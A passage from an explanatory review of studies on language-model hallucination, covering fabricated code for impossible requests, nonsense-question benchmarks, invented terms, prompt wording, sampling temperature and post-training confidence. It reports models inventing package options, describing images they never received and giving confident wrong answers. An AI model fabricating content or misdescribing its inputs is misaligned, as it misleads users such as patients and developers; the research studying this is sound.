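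Hedged compliance matters for the main puzzle because the model warns of the problem and then fabricates code in the same reply, with the same prompt and weights. Such replies accounted for roughly 10% of all replies to the impossible requests. Counting them with the refusals would raise the share of replies that flagged the problem from 31% to about 41%. These figures are approximate, because the judge's labels and the human labels agreed on the type of hallucination in only 67% of the 42 replies classified as hallucinations in both sets of labels.

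Models with lower hallucination rates tended to hedge a larger share of their hallucinations. Hedged compliance accounted for 4% of hallucinations by CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and 29% of those by the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues take this to mean that models learn first to notice that a request is suspect and later to act on it. That is plausible, but the study compares different models and doesn't follow any of them through training. Developers may also have trained newer models to add more caveats to all their answers. The correlation across all 17 models is again just short of significance (p = 0.06).

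The paper doesn't report which falsehoods produced the most hedging, but models probably expressed doubt more often about impossible tasks than about invented packages. In 59% of the hedged replies, the code would run and only its claims were false, as usually happens when a model attempts an impossible algorithm. Only 32% used a package or function that doesn't exist.

Readers can miss a warning in a model's reply. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, users asked for study resources or academic papers related to a false statement. Models objected in 65.3% of these replies, but 29.4% of all the replies mixed an objection with praise or agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed them in 60.1% of its replies. Mixed replies tended to open with the agreement. When 300 crowdworkers read replies that contained objections, they sometimes judged the replies to be neutral or even to support the false statement. This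 gives some support to Dasu and colleagues' decision to count hedged compliance as hallucination, although a reader may notice "this package does not exist" more easily than a polite qualification about sunspots.

### Nonsense questions with real terms

BullshitBench plants a different kind of falsehood, in questions that name real things but ask for something that makes no sense. Peter Gostev, who built it and works at the model-ranking company Arena, gives an example in the talk published as AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). The question asks how much of the variation in a software team's release frequency comes from the code's indentation style and how much from the average length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet answered that nobody can meaningfully measure this. Gemini began with a similar objection but then called both measures strong proxies for engineering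 culture.

The current version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. In Arena's published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads with clear pushback on 91% of questions, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 78% and Grok 4.20 at 67%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%. The page also lists Claude models in the top eleven places, down to 74%, which can't be right if Qwen 3.5 scored 78%. The scores don't include models released after early 2026.

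The low scores show that models accepted nonsense they could in principle have recognised from the question alone. The high scores are harder to interpret because all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would score 100%. The coding study included controls, which make its refusals easier to trust.

The main criticism is about what counts as failure. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 published replies, gives the example of a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it", and then built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply zero. The grading instructions require a zero for any reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, even if the model noticed the problem.

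Orbis searched the replies that judges had marked as accepted nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in about 6%. The share that expressed such doubts may be higher, since the same phrases appeared in only a third of the replies marked as clear pushback. But giving partial credit to the 6% would barely change the ranking. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average would rise from 1.352 to 1.364, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782 and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483.

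The criticism is right about the label. BullshitBench's charts show a "detection rate", but the benchmark measures whether a reply clearly rejects the question. A model that calls a term non-standard has detected a problem, and an openly invented definition is not a false claim about the law. But a user who asked for the fiduciary intensity of a resolution still gets a number with no legal meaning, so the grading is a reasonable measure of what the user receives.

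The judges are another source of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the middle grade only 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models an average of 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. These problems could change the order of models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain a gap between 91% and 48%.

Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings that differed only in how much the model reasoned. More reasoning lowered the score in 11 pairs and raised it in 8. Orbis attributes the drop partly to length, because reasoning made replies longer outside the Claude family, and the judges mark a reply down if it gives more weight to the answer than to the objection. But the correlation between added length and change in score was only −0.38, so length can't explain most of the effect.

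Some of the replies also became worse in substance. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning, it called the same question magnificent and answered it with ideas from psychology. Orbis regards the second reply as showing deeper understanding, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the question was nonsense. Gostev found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4's written reasoning, where a line questioning the premise was often followed by many paragraphs trying to solve the problem. He suspects that developers have trained models hard to solve tasks and much less to recognise when they shouldn't. This explanation fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading.

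### Invented terms and events

The coding study has only a few dozen invented package names. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 nonexistent terms, events, works and places, such as "pericline circuit" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. To check that the names were new, they searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers and discarded any that appeared there.

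They then asked, for each name, whether the thing existed. They also asked questions that assumed it did, about what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The names were the same both times, so the difference must come from the question.

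That doesn't prove that the models could distinguish fake names from real ones. The question "Does this exist?" suggests doubt, so a model might answer "no" more often even when the name is real. The rates for individual models suggest that some are more cautious in general. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its replies and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3%, but models that abstained often on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

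Jung and Gonen also score strictly, counting every reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. One of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could reasonably work out what a doctor would mean by the phrase. A reply giving that meaning would hardly be a fabrication.

Larger models don't reliably avoid the problem. The study covers 21 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on some subsets the larger, reasoning or specialised medical and legal models abstained less than small general ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model already deployed on users' devices that made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something nonexistent. Comparable Gemma and Llama models did so on about 26% and 13% of the same questions. The on-device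 model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so like the coding models it was rarely too cautious.

### Whether models react to oddity

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with requests that look ordinary, however impossible the task is. This would explain why models handle typos well and accept dotenv-vault-lite, which looks like any other package name. But they didn't measure how suspicious each request looked before they ran the models. If the only sign that a request looks suspicious is that models refuse it, the explanation is circular. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) has the same gap. It plants fictional experts generated by GPT-5.1, such as a Professor Eleanor Vance of Zurich, and lists as a limitation that nobody graded the fakes by difficulty.

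PhantomBench comes closer to a test because two people rated its invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones. If models reacted only to names that look wrong, they should have accepted nearly all of these terms, yet the six core models abstained on about two-thirds of the questions about meaning. However, the raters were fluent English speakers, not specialists. A chemist, or a model trained on a lot of chemistry, might find "entermolecule chemistry" odd where they did not.

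BullshitBench also counts against a simple version of the explanation. Its questions use real terms in normal sentences, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91% of them. A question that treats indentation style as a cause of release frequency is odd because of what it means, and a model has to know something about software to recognize that.

A better explanation may be that models detect a falsehood when it conflicts with something they have learned. A request to count distinct items in fixed memory conflicts with a known theorem. A misspelled name differs slightly from one the model has seen thousands of times, but an invented npm package doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. This would also explain why larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities than on invented packages, since they have learned more theorems but hardly any more about unpublished names.

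Conflict with stored facts can't be the whole explanation, because several models abstained on most invented names like "pericline circuit", which no stored fact rules out. They may have abstained because the names were unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare real ones, and suggest using nonexistent concepts to study rare ones. If unfamiliarity is the cause, rejecting an invented name is not strong evidence that a model can recognise nonexistence, because it might also reject a real but obscure name.

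Unfamiliarity is also poor evidence that a package doesn't exist. Most npm packages are obscure, and a developer who mentions one by name has usually seen it somewhere, so a model that assumes an unfamiliar package is real will often be right. But that assumption doesn't justify inventing the configuration options. A model could say it doesn't know the package and ask for the documentation, but the models almost never did this with the invented npm packages.

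## Experiments that change only the wording

The coding study gave each request only one wording, so it couldn't isolate the effect of framing. A better design keeps the question fixed and changes the text around it. If the model's answer then changes from right to wrong, missing knowledge can't fully explain the error.

### Questions the model can already answer

Llama-3.1-8B's switch from the polar bear to the Arctic fox comes from an experiment of this kind. Simhi and colleagues first tested which factual questions three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, could answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets with short answers. Each model answered each question six times, with three solved examples before the question each time. The software always took the most probable token for one answer and drew tokens at random at a temperature of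 0.5 for the other five.

The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly. The models met this standard on about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 32% of those in Natural Questions. They were wrong all six times on most of the other questions, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on fewer than 6% of questions.

The researchers then asked the known questions again, with a different introduction and one solved example instead of three. The table gives the share of known questions that the three models now got wrong, from the best model to the worst.

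| Introduction | What it contained | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | An ordinary request for help or for a clear, factual answer | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A particular voice, such as a hesitant, rambling user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | A story about students who only need to pass a hard test, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

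The story about Alice and Bob gives the model several reasons to do badly. It describes Bob, who has to answer, as the weaker student, says that half marks are enough, and recommends guessing over leaving a blank. Even so, the story produced only slightly more errors than the realistic prompts did. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 13.9% with the story and 10.6% with the realistic prompts. Most of these errors therefore don't depend on anything odd in the prompt.

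Some of the errors may not depend on the introduction, because the number of solved examples also fell from three to one, which could cause errors by itself. A prompt with one example and no introduction would show how many of them don't, but the main results don't include that prompt. The scoring also counts any answer that doesn't match the reference as a hallucination, even "I don't know". This probably matters little, since the researchers read 40 of the supposed errors and found only one that was essentially correct.

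The introduction did affect which questions a model got wrong. For any two kinds of introduction, the researchers divided the number of errors made under both by the number made under either. For the same model, this overlap was between 0.29 and 0.47, so more than half of the errors appeared under only one of the two. For two different models that both knew the answers, the overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16.

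### Whether the knowledge was really there

Since a model may have stored a fact that it failed to produce six times, Simhi and colleagues checked their classification with steering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it computes a reply. They recorded a model's internal state at the end of many right answers and many wrong ones, and averaged each group. If *F* is the average for right answers and *H* the average for wrong ones, steering replaces the current state *E* with

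*E*′ = *E* + *α*(*F* − *H*)

where *α* sets the strength of the change. They applied this at 48 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. Steering provides no new facts, so it should help only if the model has already stored the answer.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on questions the models had failed all six times. Across all their experiments, Simhi and colleagues report that it corrected at most 22% of errors on known questions and less than 8% on the others. This difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left about four-fifths of the errors on known questions uncorrected.

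The gap may have another cause. When a model has just answered a question correctly six times, the right answer is probably a close second even when it gives a wrong one, so almost any disturbance might bring the right answer back. Steering in a random direction would test this. If random steering corrected far fewer errors, the result would be much stronger evidence that the researchers had found a direction linked to truth.

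### Errors made with high certainty

The model's confidence does not always fall when it makes these errors, so a user could not rely on it to catch all of them. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was still above the threshold for between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts.

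The range is wide partly because different measures of certainty give different results. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, 40% of errors were high-certainty when measured by token probability, but only 20% were when measured by differences in meaning. Post-training also seems to make confidence less useful. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the errors from the version trained as an assistant had a probability of at least 0.9.

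Any threshold will misclassify some errors, so the researchers also tested whether the high-certainty errors were noise. If they were, they should occur on different questions each time the prompt changed. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts was 41% for high-certainty errors and 14% for equally sized random samples of errors. All six models showed the same pattern, so these errors seem to be tied to particular questions.

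High-certainty errors are hard to prevent. Simhi and colleagues compared several methods for making models abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. On these errors, classifiers trained on the model's internal state did better than methods that relied on the model's certainty, and special prompts did worst.

### Stable scores and changing answers

An experiment that begins with questions a model always gets right can only find answers that get worse. Rewording may also turn wrong answers into right ones, in which case the model's overall score would hardly move. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term prompt multiplicity for this situation, where several versions of a prompt give similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions. A made-up example with five questions shows how it works:

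| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The accuracy stays at 40%, but the answers to three of the five questions change. Only one question gets the right answer every time, so the score overstates what a user can rely on.

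Ganesh and colleagues call the share of questions whose answer changes at least once the ambiguity. For *n* questions it is

*α* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>i,j</sub> **1**[*G*(*p<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)) ≠ *G*(*p<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>k</sub>*))]

Here *G*(*p<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)) is the model's answer to question *k* with version *i* of the prompt, and the bracket is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they agree. One different answer is enough for a question to count toward ambiguity, so ambiguity tends to rise with the number of versions. The researchers therefore also compute each question's self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer. They treat a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 versions, a question can have two answers that differ from the rest and still be stable.

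They tested 16 open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, all from Llama 3 or earlier. In these three benchmarks, they changed different parts of the prompt:

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six solved examples | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Automatic paraphrase of the text | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
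| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

The paper's abstract reports over 50% inconsistency on Med-HALT. Ten of the 16 models exceed that figure, and the average is about 53%. A stable accuracy score can hide many changed answers. Llama-2 13B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point between versions, but Llama-2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama-3 on 31%.

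The Med-HALT figure is weak evidence about the effect of wording, however, because the researchers changed only the order of the options. The models answered with an option's label, so a model that always chose the first label would change its answer to nearly every question when the options were reordered, while its accuracy stayed at chance, which is 20% with five options. Most of the models scored below 35%, so much of the inconsistency probably comes from guessing.

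Wiki-FACTOR is closer to a test of wording. Ten paraphrases changed the answers to 37–48% of the questions, although the researchers did not check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. In Simhi's experiment, models got only 4–14% of known facts wrong. The two figures come from different tasks, but the difference makes sense if wording matters most when a model gives one answer only slightly more probability than the others.

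Some errors don't change with the prompt. In one Med-HALT question, a pregnant woman with a fever and painful joints is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. Llama-3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. It also consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Asking in another way would reveal Llama-3 8B's uncertainty, but Llama-3 8B Instruct would look reliable because it repeats the same wrong answer.

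Ganesh and colleagues go further and claim that common methods of detecting hallucinations detect consistency rather than correctness. They compared the average scores from four methods on three benchmarks, across the 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six. So the methods seem to track consistency better than correctness, but they separated right from wrong answers too often to say that they don't detect correctness.

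Connecting a model to a search system can make its answers depend even more on wording, because rewording a question also changes what the search finds. Without search, Llama-3 8B Instruct usually picked a sentence saying that a bar owner named Tarracino had retired in 1992. With a search of Wikipedia, it corrected the year to 1989, but only for the paraphrases that retrieved the right document, and its self-consistency on the question fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Search still reduced errors overall, so it is worth using and worth testing with several wordings.

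### Questions about images that aren't there

Trivia questions have right answers, unlike the request for dotenv-vault-lite. Questions about a missing image are closer to that request because they also assume something exists when it doesn't, so any details in the reply must come from the model.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as plain text, with no image or other instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

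Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

Asadi and colleagues call these replies mirages and distinguish them from hallucinations, because the model invents the input and not just a detail of the answer. Mirages are still fabrications in the sense used here. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This rule is more lenient than the one in the coding study, where a warning followed by invented code still counted as a hallucination.

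The researchers then added a system prompt like those developers often use when testing models on images. It described the model as a helpful assistant and told it to "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With this prompt, most models described missing images 90–100% of the time. The rate increased for every model except one that reasoned before answering.

The likely reason is that the instruction implies that the model has received visual data, which repeats the false premise in the question. In another experiment, models acknowledged missing images more often in ordinary chat products than when developers accessed them directly, but most of this difference disappeared when the prompt included a line saying that the message had one attachment. In both cases the question stayed the same, and the added text gave the model false information about its input. These results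 show how easily added text can make a false premise more convincing, but they don't show that a change of tone alone has the same effect.

A false statement about attachments is also realistic, because the software around the model may record that the user attached a file even if the upload failed. Asadi and colleagues simulated this by asking Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together were considerably more common than either. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

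### Telling the model that the image is missing

Models can score well above chance on image benchmarks without the images. GPT-5.1, without images, correctly answered 44% of the questions on MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, 44% on MedXpertQA-MM, which tests medical knowledge, and 48% on MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects. Random guessing would score 20–25%. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 62%, 66% and 76% respectively.

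The paper generalises too far from such results. It claims that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained by adding them. But by the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) right without images and 69% right with them, so the images added 37 points.

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1 on the same questions with a notice added to the system prompt. In it, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two. If the notice made no difference, a split as uneven as 23 to five would occur about once in a thousand tries.

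From this, the researchers infer that the model has at least two modes. In one, it behaves as if it could see an image and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. In the other, it treats the image as missing and reasons more cautiously from the text of the question. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not examine its internal workings.

The drop in accuracy could have occurred without two modes, because the notice changed several things at once. It revealed that the image was missing, asked for a guess and a written reason, and contradicted the rest of the system prompt, which still referred to the provided image. Any of these changes could reduce accuracy, and the researchers tested only one model with one version of the notice.

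Memorisation is another possible explanation. Benchmark questions circulate online, often with their answers, and a model may be more likely to recall an answer when the prompt resembles the original question. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. A sentence about a missing image has the opposite effect because it makes the prompt less like the model's training data.

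More prompts would help separate these explanations. One version could say that the image is missing without asking for a guess, another could ask for a written reason without mentioning the image, and a third could say that the image may not have loaded. If there are two modes, accuracy should drop suddenly as the warning becomes clearer. A gradual decline would suggest that the model gives more or less weight to the possibility that an image exists.

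Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark scores. GPT-5.1 scored higher when it could answer as if it had seen an image than when it was told to guess. A patient whose scan failed to upload would be better off with the lower-scoring behaviour, as long as the model also said the scan was missing.

### Instructions meant to reduce fabrication

Asking for accuracy does not seem to help much. In Simhi's experiment, prompts that demanded truthful answers produced at least as many errors on known facts as the realistic prompts, for all three models. The comparison is imperfect because some of the realistic prompts also asked for facts and warned against speculation. But if a demand for accuracy had a large effect of its own, the truthful prompts should have had an error rate more than a few percentage points lower than that of a hesitant user's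 rambling prompt.

A warning about false information can have a larger effect. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Averaged over the models, 66% of the replies repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt reduced the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

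Even without the warning, the models' rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%, according to Medical Economics (2025), and a small model derived from DeepSeek had the highest. Newer models may not be better. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 follow-up found a rate of 65% for GPT-5 on the same test, 12 points higher than GPT-4o's. Respan's summary is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the original study.

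*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, presents the warning as a practical way to reduce the risk. The warning seems worth adding, since it is only one line long and prevented about a third of the errors, but the remaining 44% error rate is still very high for a medical tool. Because every case in the study contained a falsehood, the results can't show how often the same warning would make a model question a real but rare disease. A clinical test would need real cases as controls, like the solvable requests in the coding study.

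Kim and colleagues found that permission to say "I don't know" can prevent most confident errors, but they tested it only on questions that the models had previously got wrong, so there were few correct answers to lose. In other tests, the number of correct answers lost depends heavily on the model. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain on SimpleQA, it gave about six fewer correct answers per hundred questions than when it had to guess, and about 56 fewer wrong ones. Few users would object to that trade-off when asking for obscure facts. Moon's smaller models abstained on 91% of questions when a line in the prompt allowed it, so they can't have got more than 9% right, however many they could have answered correctly without that line.

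## Experiments with temperature and repeated sampling

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai in response to the same prompt because the software sampled tokens at random. Researchers have varied the sampling temperature to see whether a lower setting reduces fabrication. They have also asked models the same question many times to see which errors recur and whether disagreement between answers can reveal an error.

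### How temperature changes the choice of token

The software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it turns the logits into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between logits, and those above 1 narrow them. In the earlier example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2, they become 51%, 31% and 19%.

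*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the limits at both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, unless two tokens tie. As the temperature grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. Token scores are divided by the temperature, which is impossible at 0, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

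Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated in a few of them. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.9 both remove the third token and leave 73% and 27%. Neither setting changes which token ranks first.

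An invented example shows how temperature interacts with wording. Suppose a reply to a question about a nonexistent package can begin only with "I don't know" or a fabricated answer, each treated as a single token. With one wording of the question, "I don't know" leads by 0.2 logits, so the probability of fabrication at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + exp(0.2/*T*)). With a second wording, the fabricated answer leads by 0.3 logits.

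| Temperature | Fabrication, first wording | Fabrication, second wording | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 82% | 54% |
| Near 0 | Never | Always | 50% |

At a temperature of 1, the two wordings differ by only 12 percentage points, which someone who tried each a few times would probably not notice. At a temperature near zero, the model always abstains with one wording and always fabricates with the other. Lowering the temperature thus reduces variation between samples but can magnify differences between prompts.

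Greedy decoding can also hide a difference. If the second wording had instead increased the lead of "I don't know" from 0.2 to 1, fabrication at a temperature of 1 would have fallen from 45% to 27%. Greedy decoding would have shown no change, because the model would have abstained with both wordings.

A developer who inspects the model's probabilities may not see the effect of temperature. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, common inference software and OpenAI's interface typically report probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the software uses to pick the token. With the second wording at a temperature of 0.2, the developer would see a probability of 57% for a token that the software picks 82% of the time.

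### Whether a lower temperature reduces fabrication

In the invented example, the average fabrication rate hardly changes with temperature, because it rises for one wording and falls about as much for the other. Real benchmarks also mix prompts where the model's most likely reply is correct with prompts where it is false, so their average fabrication rate may not change much either.

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, reports that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination. Omar and colleagues found no significant reduction in hallucination at temperature 0 in their clinical study. In the coding study, the models hallucinated on over half of the impossible requests, although nearly all the models ran at temperature 0.

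*Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents. The average number of detected hallucinations per rewrite fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1, the opposite of what most people would expect. With all the paper's defences switched on, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24. However, the published counts imply only 25 rewrites per setting, so the total rose only from three hallucinations to six. The fall isn't reliable either, because the standard deviation was larger than the average at every temperature.

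Other studies did find more errors at higher temperatures. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe molecules from a text code for their structure. As they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, the descriptions became less factually consistent. Their score measures agreement with descriptions by MolT5, a model trained on molecules, so true statements that MolT5 did not make may also lower it. Consistency was low in any case, with six of the seven models scoring below 14% at the default temperature of 0.6 and the one trained on chemistry scoring 21%. Randomness is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

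Very high temperatures cause a different problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate people in business experiments, at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4, and reports that high settings often led to hallucinations. A token whose logit is 4 below the top token's is about 1/55 as likely to be drawn as the top token at a temperature of 1, but more than a third as likely at a temperature of 4. Because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, the unsuitable ones together then make up a large share of the draws. The output becomes garbled or invalid, unlike the fluent documentation that models write for packages such as dotenv-vault-lite.

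*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, points out that lowering the temperature can make output more repeatable but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong information in the model's parameters.

### Temperature zero in practice

Greedy decoding often produces different replies to the same prompt, though in theory it should always produce the same one. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split a model's large sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

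These differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. If "I don't know" and a fabricated answer were nearly tied, the model could abstain on one run and fabricate on another with the same prompt, even at temperature 0.

Many users can't choose the temperature. *HalluHard* ran most of its models at 0 but reports that the GPT models have no temperature setting. It left the Gemini models at 1, because Google strongly recommends that value for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. Commercial models being compared therefore often differ in temperature as well as in weights. Anyone running an open-weight model can set its temperature.

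### Confident errors before and after post-training

Temperature makes little difference when one token is much more likely than the others. If a wrong answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, the sampler picks it 98% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time at 0.7. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether post-training makes such errors more common.

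They compared five base models with the assistant versions that developers had made from them. The models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each answered 22,267 short factual questions with greedy decoding, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer of *n* tokens as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

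*p̄* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

They counted wrong answers with a *p̄* of at least 0.95. This is slightly looser than requiring 95% confidence in the whole answer, since a three-token answer passes if its first token has a probability of 86% and the other two are certain.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, assistant | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
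|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% → 23% |

The increases of 10 to 35 times are so large partly because the assistants were near-certain far more often, including when they were right. Qwen3-8B's near-certain right answers rose from 1,885 to 5,140. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is a better guide to how far a user can rely on a near-certain answer. Such answers were wrong about one time in 30 for the base models, and between one time in ten and one time in four for the assistants.

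Two people checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were mistakes. Most of the errors named something real. For example, Qwen3-8B named Yukio Mishima as the winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Yasunari Kawabata won. Such errors are hallucinations but not fabrications, so the study doesn't show how confident the same models would be about an invented package.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Another of its tables lists 92 near-certain errors for Qwen3-8B before post-training and 924 after, a 10-fold increase instead of 35-fold. One table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% with post-training, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions. Near-certain errors increase sharply in every version of the figures, so the direction of the result seems sound, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

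Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a publicly documented series of models built from LLaMA-3.1-8B, through its training. The base model made 63 near-certain errors. It made 258 after training on example replies, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 852 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The average answer was about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the rise.

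They attribute much of the increase to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs. For each pair, DPO minimises

−ln *σ*(*β*Δ), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

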